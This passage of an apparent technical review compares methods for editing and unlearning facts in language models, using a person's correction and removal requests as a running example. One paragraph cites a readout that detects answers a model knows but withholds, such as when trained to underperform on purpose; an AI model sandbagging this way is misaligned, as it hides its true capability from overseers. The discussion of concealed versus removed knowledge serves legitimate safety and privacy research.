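He and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods, making hundreds of updates one after another. They counted an answer as correct if the target appeared in its first 30 tokens. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after 839 invented changes to facts from Wikidata. The questions in the last column mostly require reasoning from the new fact. For example, if Leonardo DiCaprio were a Syrian citizen, the currency of his country would be the Syrian pound.

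| Method | New answer | Reworded questions | Other facts kept | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5% | 42.4% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| WISE | 1.9% | 2.4% | 88.7% | 6.4% |
| GRACE | 95.4% | 0.1% | 98.4% | 8.0% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 98.0% | 35.3% |

SCR was the only method that did well on new answers and reworded questions without losing other facts. The gap was smaller on ZsRE, where AlphaEdit came within two points of SCR on new answers and reworded questions, but not on consequences. AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama 2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama 3. Better settings might therefore have helped some of the editors.

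Ren and colleagues, who include all three of SCR's developers, later tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. After a sequence of ZsRE edits, SCR averaged 60.2% over the four measures and AlphaEdit 24.2%. Edited reasoning models often returned to the outdated fact while working through a problem. SCR slows down answers, though, because it adds a memory search and a longer prompt.

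SCR would suit the request to update Halloran's employer. The memory could contain a statement that she now works for the port authority and used to work for Corvin Marine, preserving the history that an edit might overwrite. For the Rotterdam claim, the memory could contain a statement that nobody has confirmed where she trained, although He and colleagues didn't test statements of that kind.

SCR would not meet a demand to remove Halloran's address. After an update changes DiCaprio's citizenship from America to Syria, one of the tests for keeping other facts asks for his country of citizenship "which is not Syria", and the correct answer is America. SCR therefore gets credit for leaving the old fact available. The developer could store an instruction not to give out Halloran's address, but it would work only when the retriever found it and the model followed it. Anyone running the model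 without the memory could still ask for the address, because the weights would be unchanged.

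## Finding where a fact is processed, and whether that helps the choice

A selector can't determine the purpose of a request by examining the model, but knowing where the model processes a fact might help it choose a method. The location would matter if editing worked better for facts processed in one place and unlearning worked better for facts processed in another. Researchers have several ways of finding the location, and they disagree about how much knowing the location helps with an update.

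### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find a layer for ROME to edit. The technique runs a model three ways on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
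3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its clean version. The later layers then compute as usual.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carried information that the model needed. The size of this effect is

$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter most.

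Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

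Like GeoEdit's angle, the map for Ruth Halloran's address is the same whether she wants the address corrected or removed.

### Whether a trace predicts success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing finds the fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already knew and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. To compare facts, they measured the fraction of the probability lost to noise that each restoration recovered. In their Space Needle example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so a restoration that raised it to 46.2% would score 0.5.

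At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing score and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other tasks and three more ways of changing the weights, and those results varied more. One of the tasks, fact erasure, lowers the probability of the true answer, which is an unlearning objective. Across all the tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most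 3.2 percentage points.

A fact can be easy to change at a layer that normally has little to do with it. One proposed explanation is that each layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

This experiment is directly relevant to a selector because it tested both writing a new answer and erasing the old one on the same facts. A fact's trace barely predicted success at either, so it would be a poor guide to which would work better. However, the experiment used small, old models and judged success only by answers to prompts. It didn't test whether the old facts would come back after further training.

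### Looking up a fact and producing the answer

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing is a poor guide but argued that other ways of locating facts work better. They divide recall into two stages. In the first, fact lookup, the model reads an athlete's name, and feed-forward blocks in fairly early layers add information such as the athlete's sport to the name's vector. In the second, later attention heads and feed-forward blocks extract the sport and turn it into the next word.

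Methods that measure only effects on the output may identify the extraction stage. Changing that stage could stop the model from answering one form of question, but the model could still look up the fact and use it to answer another form.

Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage differently for each of two datasets. The first covers 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply over layers 2–7 in Gemma 7B and layers 2–8 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, so they selected the feed-forward blocks in those layers. The second dataset, CounterFact, has too many different answers for such probes, so they first found the components that directly affect the output, then the feed-forward blocks that influence the answer through those components.

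They fine-tuned only the selected components, with additional losses on retained facts and general text. For comparison, they did the same with components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of it) and at random, and they also fine-tuned the whole model. The tasks were:

- editing 16 or 64 athletes to play one of the other two sports;
- editing every athlete in one sport to play golf;
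- unlearning the sport of every athlete in one sport, with no replacement;
- editing 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, either together or, for the 64, in four successive groups.

Editing nearly any choice of components worked on the original prompts, but results on multiple-choice questions differed widely. When the edits changed individual athletes' sports, models edited at the lookup stage chose the new sport more often than models edited anywhere else, by over 40 percentage points. Lookup edits were also the most reliable on CounterFact multiple-choice questions and did slightly less damage to neighbouring facts. When the edits changed all of a sport's athletes to golf, the location made little difference.

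Guo and colleagues tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the original sports of half the edited athletes, then checking their answers for the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63% of the original answers, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. But fine-tuning the whole model, or random parts of it, gave results similar to those of the lookup edits. The test is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for fact lookup. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

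For unlearning, the table shows percentage accuracy after models had to forget that every basketball player in the dataset plays basketball.

| Components changed | Forget set | Retain set | Forget set, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
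| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

Results on the original prompt can be misleading. Attribution patching reduced accuracy on that prompt to zero, yet the model still picked basketball in more than three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup did much better, but it beat fine-tuning the whole model by less than nine points.

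However, all the basketball players in the unlearning test were in the forget set, and the retain set contained only baseball and football players. A model that never answered "basketball" would therefore get perfect scores on both sets. The model's accuracy of 11% on the four-option multiple-choice questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, may mean that it had learned to avoid the word.

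The two-stage explanation also fits the results for attribution patching better than those for causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 50–60% of the parameters in the extraction stage and only 9% of those in the lookup stage, as the explanation predicts. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction parameters and 36% of the lookup parameters, so its failures can't simply come from missing the lookup stage.

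### Whether the location favours one method

Targeting the same location improved both editing and unlearning in these experiments. Information about where the model retrieves Halloran's employer and address could therefore help a selector target an update, but the selector would still need a way to choose between editing and unlearning. CoME's method for selecting vector entries has the same limitation, since it runs only after CoME is given both the old and new answers.

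The location could still help with the choice if it improved one method more than the other. The two whole-sport tasks give the closest comparison. In the editing task, where every player had to switch to golf, all the locations gave similar results, while in the unlearning task the multiple-choice score ranged from 11% for fact lookup to 85% for causal tracing. This suggests that the location matters more for unlearning.

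The edits to individual athletes contradict that, because location mattered a great deal for editing there too. The number and variety of the changes may matter more than the method. If every basketball player becomes a golfer, the model can learn one general rule, and fine-tuning almost any part of the model may be enough. Edits that give individual athletes different new sports don't follow such a rule. The published scores also aren't directly comparable, because the editing results average over three models and three sports while the unlearning results cover only basketball.

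Even if real, a difference of this kind would help the selector with individual requests only if it varied between facts, with some facts' locations favouring editing and others' favouring unlearning. Guo and colleagues report averages over groups of facts, which can't show this variation. The experiment by Hase and colleagues could have shown it, at least for causal tracing, but the traces predicted too little.

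### Planting facts in known weights

Later studies also disagree about whether the location matters for unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the assumption that changing specific parameters removes knowledge effectively, and concluded that it doesn't hold. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes what appears to be the same study and reports that changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing targeted ones. By contrast, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly deleting them removed the associated knowledge.

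One reason for the disagreement is that nobody knows for certain where a model stores an ordinary fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, including email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

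Boglioni and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods changed the right weights. They scored how strongly a method had changed each weight, then calculated the chance that a random weight from the forget groups scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that ignores location scores 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although the model's answers suggested that it had forgotten nearly everything. AlphaEdit and another method that first locates the knowledge did no better.

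Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle", a simple gradient-based method that was given the weights to change. It scored 0.915, made the model forget the email addresses and did little damage to the retain set. It was also the most resistant to an attack that trains the model on other people's details and then prompts it for the forgotten ones, although SimNPO resisted just as well for phone and driver's licence numbers.

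The oracle's success is good evidence that targeting the right location can make forgetting more durable. But planted facts are an unusually favourable case, because Boglioni and colleagues confined them to chosen weights. Ordinary training could spread Halloran's address much more widely.

Accurately locating a fact may not identify the best weights to change. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified where a fact had been planted, but the location didn't predict which intervention would work better. Other comparisons in the paper showed that the best parameters to change depended on the unlearning objective and the kind of personal detail. Damage to other knowledge also depends on more than location. With the same data and methods, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found less damage in models that kept forgotten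 and retained knowledge more separate.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) argues that the parts of a model responsible for a task can move during training, so locations found beforehand may be a poor guide to later updates. Factual knowledge seems to move less because it depends mostly on feed-forward blocks, which may be why locating it has often worked better than choosing parameters at random.

### Attention as a second place to edit

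ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change only feed-forward blocks. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned this restriction after tracing 1,000 prompts through Qwen2.5 7B. Feed-forward blocks had their strongest effects in the middle layers, as in GPT-2 XL, but attention blocks also had strong effects in roughly the first five layers. They conclude that attention stores facts too, and that editing only feed-forward blocks can leave outdated knowledge behind.

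Its editor, IntAttn-Edit, treats the output matrix of an attention block as another store of keys and values. It calculates an update for each kind of block and scales the two updates according to the effects found by tracing. The paper reports that IntAttn-Edit outperforms existing editors, especially on batches of edits.

Tracing shows that the output of an attention block carries information the model needs, but tracing alone can't establish that attention stores the facts. The block might only be combining the tokens of a name, such as "Space" and "Needle", so that a later block can look up the subject. Guo and colleagues also found attention heads that affected how the model represented an athlete's sport, but left them out of their updates partly because the heads could have been combining tokens.

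### KUDA: choosing layers for unlearning

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use causal tracing in *KUDA* to choose where to unlearn. Tracing takes two to three hours on most of their models, so they run it only once per model, using 1,000 general facts instead of the forget set. They average the effect of restoring each feed-forward block and list the layers with the largest effects.

KUDA then looks for a window of neighbouring layers in which more than half are on the list. It starts from the middle of the list and moves towards deeper layers until it finds one. For example, if the listed layers are 3 to 9 and the window covers four layers, KUDA would start at layer 6 and check layers 5 to 8. All four are on the list, so it would use them.

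The method changes only the second feed-forward matrix in each selected layer. Its forgetting loss reduces the cosine similarity between the new and original hidden states $h$ at the last of these layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(1-\cos\langle h_{\text{new}},h_{\text{old}}\rangle)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and a lower $\beta$ makes forgetting stronger. A second loss keeps hidden states for the retain set close to their original values, and a projection like AlphaEdit's removes most of the part of the update that would affect retained text.

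The table shows Fang and colleagues' results for KUDA on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. A model without that knowledge should score about 25%.

| Model | Method | Hazardous knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Before unlearning | 51.6% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr 7B | RMU | 28.4% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | KUDA | 28.0% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before unlearning | 48.8% | 63.3% |
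| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 27.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUDA | 26.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Before unlearning | 56.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | RMU | 35.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | KUDA | 27.1% | 68.9% |

KUDA did clearly better than RMU on Qwen3 but only slightly better on Zephyr. These comparisons don't isolate the value of tracing, because the two methods also use different losses and KUDA adds the projection. In a separate test that varied only the layers, updates to layers 12–15 or 21–24 failed to remove the knowledge, while updates to layers chosen from 4–9, where tracing had found strong feed-forward effects, worked consistently well.

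This is consistent with Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer matters a lot. They showed that tracing an individual fact helps little with that choice, and KUDA doesn't trace individual facts. Because KUDA reuses one set of layers for every request to the same model, the layers would be identical for Halloran's employer, her home address and the Rotterdam claim, so they can't help a selector tell these requests apart.

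## Whether representations show that knowledge is separable, concealed or removed

Internal representations might show where a fact about a person is stored and whether the model keeps it separate from other facts about them, so that a selector could treat those facts differently. They might also show whether a fact missing from the model's ordinary answers is *concealed*, meaning it can still be recovered from the model, or *removed*, meaning it can't. Shankar and colleagues add an intermediate state, in which the fact's internal traces are weaker but not gone.

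### What a sparse autoencoder extracts

A single number in a hidden state rarely stands for one idea. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites the hidden state as a sum of features, each with its own direction. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into feature activations $z_q(h)$, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the matching directions $d_q$:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_q z_q(h)\,d_q .$$

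Training reduces the difference between $h$ and $\hat h$, while a penalty keeps most activations at zero. Ideally, one feature responds to harbours and another to dates, and an experimenter can subtract one without affecting the other.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, found that features trained this way are bad at picking out one person. Subtracting them harmed the knowledge the model should keep almost as much as the knowledge it should lose. They trace this to the training objective. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of uncorrelated components, where component $j$ has average squared length $E_j$ (its energy) and the autoencoder captures a share $C_j$ of it. Under idealised assumptions, the reconstruction error is

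$$\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j).$$

If the general style of biographies has an energy of 300 and the facts about one author have an energy of 1, capturing another 1% of the style lowers the error by 3. Capturing the author's facts perfectly lowers it by only 1, so training favours the style.

To measure the gap in a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues found the three directions along which retained and Wikipedia text varied most. They removed these directions from the hidden states for the forget set, then found the three strongest directions in what remained. The retained and Wikipedia text had about 329 times as much energy along its three directions as the forget set had along its own. This ratio overstates the difference, because only the forget set had lost its strongest shared directions. But the gap was far smaller when they split the same data at random, so the procedure alone doesn't explain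 it.

### A filter for one author at a time

SCALPEL adds a training term that rewards features for responding to one target and not to other text. Each target is one author from TOFU. A second language model rewrites the material about that author as biographies, paraphrases and multi-step questions. Translating the text into another language and back varies the wording further, but the names, dates, titles and relations stay the same.

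For each token $i$, SCALPEL compares the feature activations with those of other tokens. $P(i)$ contains tokens from text about the same author, and $N(i)$ contains tokens from retained or Wikipedia text. The added loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P(i)}e^{\,s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in P(i)}e^{\,s_{ij}/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N(i)}e^{\,s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a setting. With one token in each group and $\tau=0.1$, the loss is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.5. It drops below 0.001 if the similarity is 0.9 for the same author and 0.2 for the background. The full version of SCALPEL also has a separate block of features for structure that all the text shares, and never subtracts anything in that block.

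SCALPEL then scores each feature by dividing its average activation on text about the author by its average on background text. A feature that averages 2 on the author and 0.1 on the background scores about 20. SCALPEL pools the high-scoring features for all the authors to forget into one set $S$ and subtracts them while the model runs. Leaving out a rescaling step, the new hidden state is

$$\tilde h=h-\alpha\sum_{q\in S}z_q(h)\,d_q .$$

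The filter uses the same set of selected features for every question, but how much it subtracts depends on the input. It leaves the hidden state unchanged if the question activates none of these features, and changes it substantially if the question activates one strongly. At $\alpha=1$ the filter cancels the feature's contribution exactly, and at higher values it pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction. Zehavi and colleagues tried values up to 32.

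Like GRACE, SCALPEL leaves the model's weights unchanged. It therefore conceals knowledge, and Zehavi and colleagues don't claim that it deletes anything.

### Results on TOFU

The table shows each method's best score during tuning on three small models. The score is the average probability of the correct answers on two sets of other questions, minus the probability of the correct answers on the forget set. A model scores about zero if it is so badly damaged that every answer has a probability near zero. NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation) is an older way of splitting activations into parts.

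| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.020 | about 0 | 0.020 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive autoencoder, one block | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL, two blocks | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

On Qwen and Llama, the standard autoencoder did little better than destroying the model. Contrastive training made the filter about as good as the two methods that change the weights. Zehavi and colleagues ran the main tests five times per model and found a similar pattern.

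It is less clear how specific the features need to be. On Qwen, the five best features for each author had an average specificity score of 1.9 with standard training, 4.0 with contrastive training and 24.5 with the separate blocks. The last increase did not improve the tuning result. When Zehavi and colleagues subtracted features one at a time, those with higher scores usually did less harm to retained answers, but features with similar scores could have quite different effects. The score measures how strongly a feature responds, not what its direction does in later layers.

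### Two facts about one person

SCALPEL's training treats all text about an author as matching, which pulls that author's employer, birthplace and address towards the same features. This suits a request to forget the whole person, but Ruth Halloran wants her employer corrected and her address removed. If one feature responds to both facts, the selector gets the same signal for both and can't use it to treat them differently. Subtracting the feature would also weaken both answers.

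SCALPEL could in principle target a single fact and treat the other facts about Halloran as part of the background, but Zehavi and colleagues haven't tested this. Even different people aren't fully separate, since several of the forgotten authors shared features. This happens because the training contrasts each author with retained text but not with the other forgotten authors. Subtracting a shared feature for one author could therefore affect another.

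Research on editing has found the same kind of mixing. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that a subject's representation combines many of its attributes, so an edit to one attribute can disturb the rest. Their dataset, FINE-KED, tests facts that share a subject with the edited fact but don't logically depend on it. For example, changing who is president of the United States should not change the model's answer about the country's capital. The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B.

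| Method | New answer | Other facts about the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 23.9% | 80.9% |
| ROME | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.2% | 65.6% |
| MEMIT, with extra facts to protect | 97.2% | 66.3% |
| DiKE | 99.1% | 70.6% |

DiKE, their own method, trains a module to split the subject's representation in two. It takes the hidden state for the subject, $h_s$, and the one for the relation, $h_r$, and computes

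$$z_{\text{target}}=f(W_1h_s+W_2h_r),\qquad z_{\text{other}}=f(W_3h_s+W_4h_r),$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function. During training, the model has to answer the target question from the first vector and other questions about the subject from the second. A further part of the module recombines the two vectors. To edit a fact, DiKE changes the first vector and tries to keep the second the same. It then multiplies the weight change from MEMIT's formula by

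$$(W_3^{\top}W_3+I)^{-1}.$$

The change along a direction shrinks to a tenth if $W_3$ responds to that direction with strength 3, and stays at full size if $W_3$ does not respond to it.

This matrix is the same for every fact, because Zhang and colleagues leave out $f$ when deriving it and the relation then cancels. DiKE therefore protects the same directions whether it is editing Halloran's employer or her address, and the relation affects only the new value it writes. This may partly explain why the separation is incomplete and DiKE still loses ten percentage points on other facts about the subject. Like DiKE, a selector could read the subject and relation together, since even a bare request for "Ruth Halloran, home address" names both. But Zhang and colleagues tested the module only for editing.

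### A test for concealed knowledge

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, propose a test for whether unlearning has removed a model's knowledge of a person or only concealed it. They use it to evaluate their three-stage Knowledge Immunization Framework, which a later version of the paper calls ERUF.

1. It runs the model on prompts about a person and subtracts the average activations for comparison inputs. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the person's *activation signature* $d$.
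2. It adds a small module that changes the hidden state to $h+\alpha\langle h,d\rangle d$. With $\alpha=-1$, nothing remains along the signature.
3. It trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the resulting refusals, penalising both the old answer and any use of the person's name. The module is then no longer necessary.

The first version of the paper used random noise as the comparison, which is weak because text about anybody differs from noise. The later version mostly uses activations for other people.

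The test combines two measures. The mention rate is the share of prompts for which the model's answer names the person. EL10 measures how much probability the model gives to the name early in its answer. When the mention rate is at most 5%, Mahmood and colleagues call the result "true erasure" if EL10 is below 1 and "obfuscation" if it is above 1. They call any result with a mention rate above 5% "instability".

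| Model | Mention rate | EL10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.020 | True erasure |
| Llama 8B | 0% | 0.066 | True erasure |
| Mistral 3B | 0% | 0.064 | True erasure |
| Qwen 14B | 0% | 0.038 | True erasure |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0% | 6.19 | Obfuscation |
| Llama 3B | 0% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 3B | 6.67% | 0.028 | Instability |
| DeepSeek 3B | 13.33% | 33.20 | Instability |

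These labels can depend on very few answers. The mention rates are all multiples of 1/30, so Qwen 3B probably failed because of two answers, even though it had the second-lowest EL10 of the nine models.

A bigger problem is that EL10 measures output probabilities, not hidden states, and the training penalises the name directly, so a low score may only mean that the model has learned to avoid the name. When Mahmood and colleagues dropped the name penalty, EL10 on Llama 8B rose from 0.066 to 1.275 and the result changed from true erasure to obfuscation.

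Results on questions from another dataset suggest that many facts survived. Mahmood and colleagues tested Llama 8B on four musicians it was supposed to have forgotten. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the average overlap with the correct answers fell only from 0.79 to 0.60, and for Taylor Swift from 0.90 to 0.80. Recovery attempts still succeeded 5–34% of the time, depending on the kind of question, compared with 40–89% before unlearning. The later version therefore says the method doesn't guarantee deletion.

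Mahmood and colleagues found that Llama 8B's hidden states moved 5.9 times as far for prompts about the forgotten people as for unrelated prompts. This suggests a targeted change, but like the CKA results, it doesn't show that the information is gone.

The comparison with other methods is less useful because some of them hardly worked. For example, *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUNAR, which is designed to move activations to regions where the model responds that it can't answer. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, LUNAR moved the hidden states by an amount that rounds to zero, and the model still named the person 73% of the time, probably because the settings were wrong.

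### Checking whether the knowledge comes back

A more direct test for removal is brief retraining on related material, which Guo and colleagues used on edited models. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) used it to compare their unlearning method with five others on three models and five datasets. The datasets covered hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about real people and two kinds of unwanted behaviour. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, their method reduced the probability of the old answers, measured after retraining, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of the other methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the hazardous biology answers was 0.017 after unlearning and rose to only 0.033 after retraining.

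Sondej and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one behind SCALPEL. In the hidden states for the forget set, the directions with the most variation correspond to common words and broad topics, such as "virus", which also appear in retained text. Directions with less variation respond to narrower content. In the part of the weight change they analysed, 33–41% of the change from rival methods was in the 50 directions with the most variation, as was 34% of the change from retraining. Retraining therefore easily reverses the changes those methods make.

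RepSelect puts only about 6% there. It finds the main directions $v_i$ of the forget-set gradient, with singular values $\lambda_i$, and weakens the strong ones before changing the weights. An activation $a$ becomes

$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a,v_i\rangle v_i ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values used. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest one keeps a tenth of its size.

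One published figure complicates this explanation. The text to forget varied about four times as much as retained text along the strongest directions, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the weakest. A relative score like SCALPEL's might therefore rate the strong directions as more specific to the target. The weak directions are still safer to change, because retained text varies little along them in absolute terms.

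The large ratios also partly reflect the rules of the comparison, which required every method to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount. Under that limit, NPO and RMU barely reduced the hazardous answers on Llama.

RepSelect gives good evidence that some unlearning lasts longer, but like the CKA measurements, this evidence is available only after an update.

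### From a reading to a recommendation

Finding a fact in a model's representations is more informative than failing to find it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a readout that detects answers a model has learned but doesn't give, for example because it was trained to perform badly on purpose. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, the readout falls to its level for facts the model never learned. The paper treats this as erasure because prompts no longer recover the answer, but it acknowledges that further training can restore some of the knowledge. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also reports that biology knowledge unlearned with NPO was highly vulnerable to recovery. Someone choosing a method can take a positive reading as evidence that Halloran's address is still in the model, but can't safely assume from a negative reading that the address is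 gone.

A positive probe result is also limited evidence, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. A probe can learn to combine parts of a hidden state in a way that no later layer does. Training the same probe on shuffled labels shows how much it can memorise. A better check is to change what the probe reads and see whether the model's answers change. Zehavi and colleagues did this with single features and found differences between features with similar scores, so a selector shouldn't rely on the score alone.

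Earlier updates can also make a probe unreliable. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) reports that a classifier could tell an original model from its NPO-unlearned version using only final-layer activations. Its accuracy was at least 99.4% on all four models tested, even for prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. A probe trained before such an update would be applied to activations unlike those in its training data, though this doesn't prove that a probe for a particular fact would fail.

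In Mahmood and colleagues' test of successive updates, the model named five people on 80% of prompts before any update. After it had unlearned five other people, it named the first five on 57% of prompts, although EL10 barely changed. A selector that judged the model's knowledge by its answers would therefore underestimate what it knew about the first five.

Cut-off values may not transfer between models either. Zehavi and colleagues tuned SCALPEL's feature threshold separately for each model. The threshold that worked best for the one-block version on Qwen was 12.7, but that version's best features scored only 4.0 on average. So for many authors, probably no feature passed the threshold, and the method fell back on the single best one. None of these studies tested whether a threshold chosen on one model works on another, but after the same unlearning method, EL10 varied from 0.066 on Llama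 8B to 3.06 on Llama 3B.

A selector could learn some of these differences from examples, but searches of arXiv found no dataset that labels update requests with the method that worked best.

### How to create the missing labels

An experiment could produce such labels by trying several methods on the same facts.

1. Train a model on invented people, each with an employer, a home address and a place of training. State some facts often and others rarely, give two conflicting values for some, and leave some out altogether.
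2. For each fact, write one request for a correction and one for removal, plus a version that doesn't state the purpose.
3. Record the model's answers and hidden states. Then edit the fact in one copy of the model, unlearn it in another, do both in a third and leave a fourth unchanged.
4. Score each copy twice, once for each purpose. For a correction, check the new answer under several wordings. For a removal, compare the copy with a model that never saw the fact, both before and after brief retraining. In both cases, test other facts about the same person, facts about similar people and general knowledge.
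5. Convert the scores into costs using weights fixed in advance, and repeat the updates to see how much the results vary. Record the cost of every method, and call the result a tie if the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

The dataset should record the drawbacks of every method, not only which one did best, because choosing a slightly worse method matters much less than leaking an address. It should also include real facts that the model learned in pretraining. Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU because tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more durable than it is.

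The experiment should then compare three selectors. The first would use only the request, the second would also use the model's answers and their probabilities, and the third would add hidden states. Using hidden states would be justified only if the third selector performed better than the second on people, relations and model families absent from its training data. The comparison should be repeated after the model has already received 10 and 100 updates, without changing the selectors' thresholds.

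The paired requests also provide a check on the experiment, because a selector given only a fact's hidden states can't score above 50% on pairs where the best method differs. A higher score would mean that the purpose had leaked into the selector's input, perhaps because the experimenters recorded the hidden states while the model was processing the full request.
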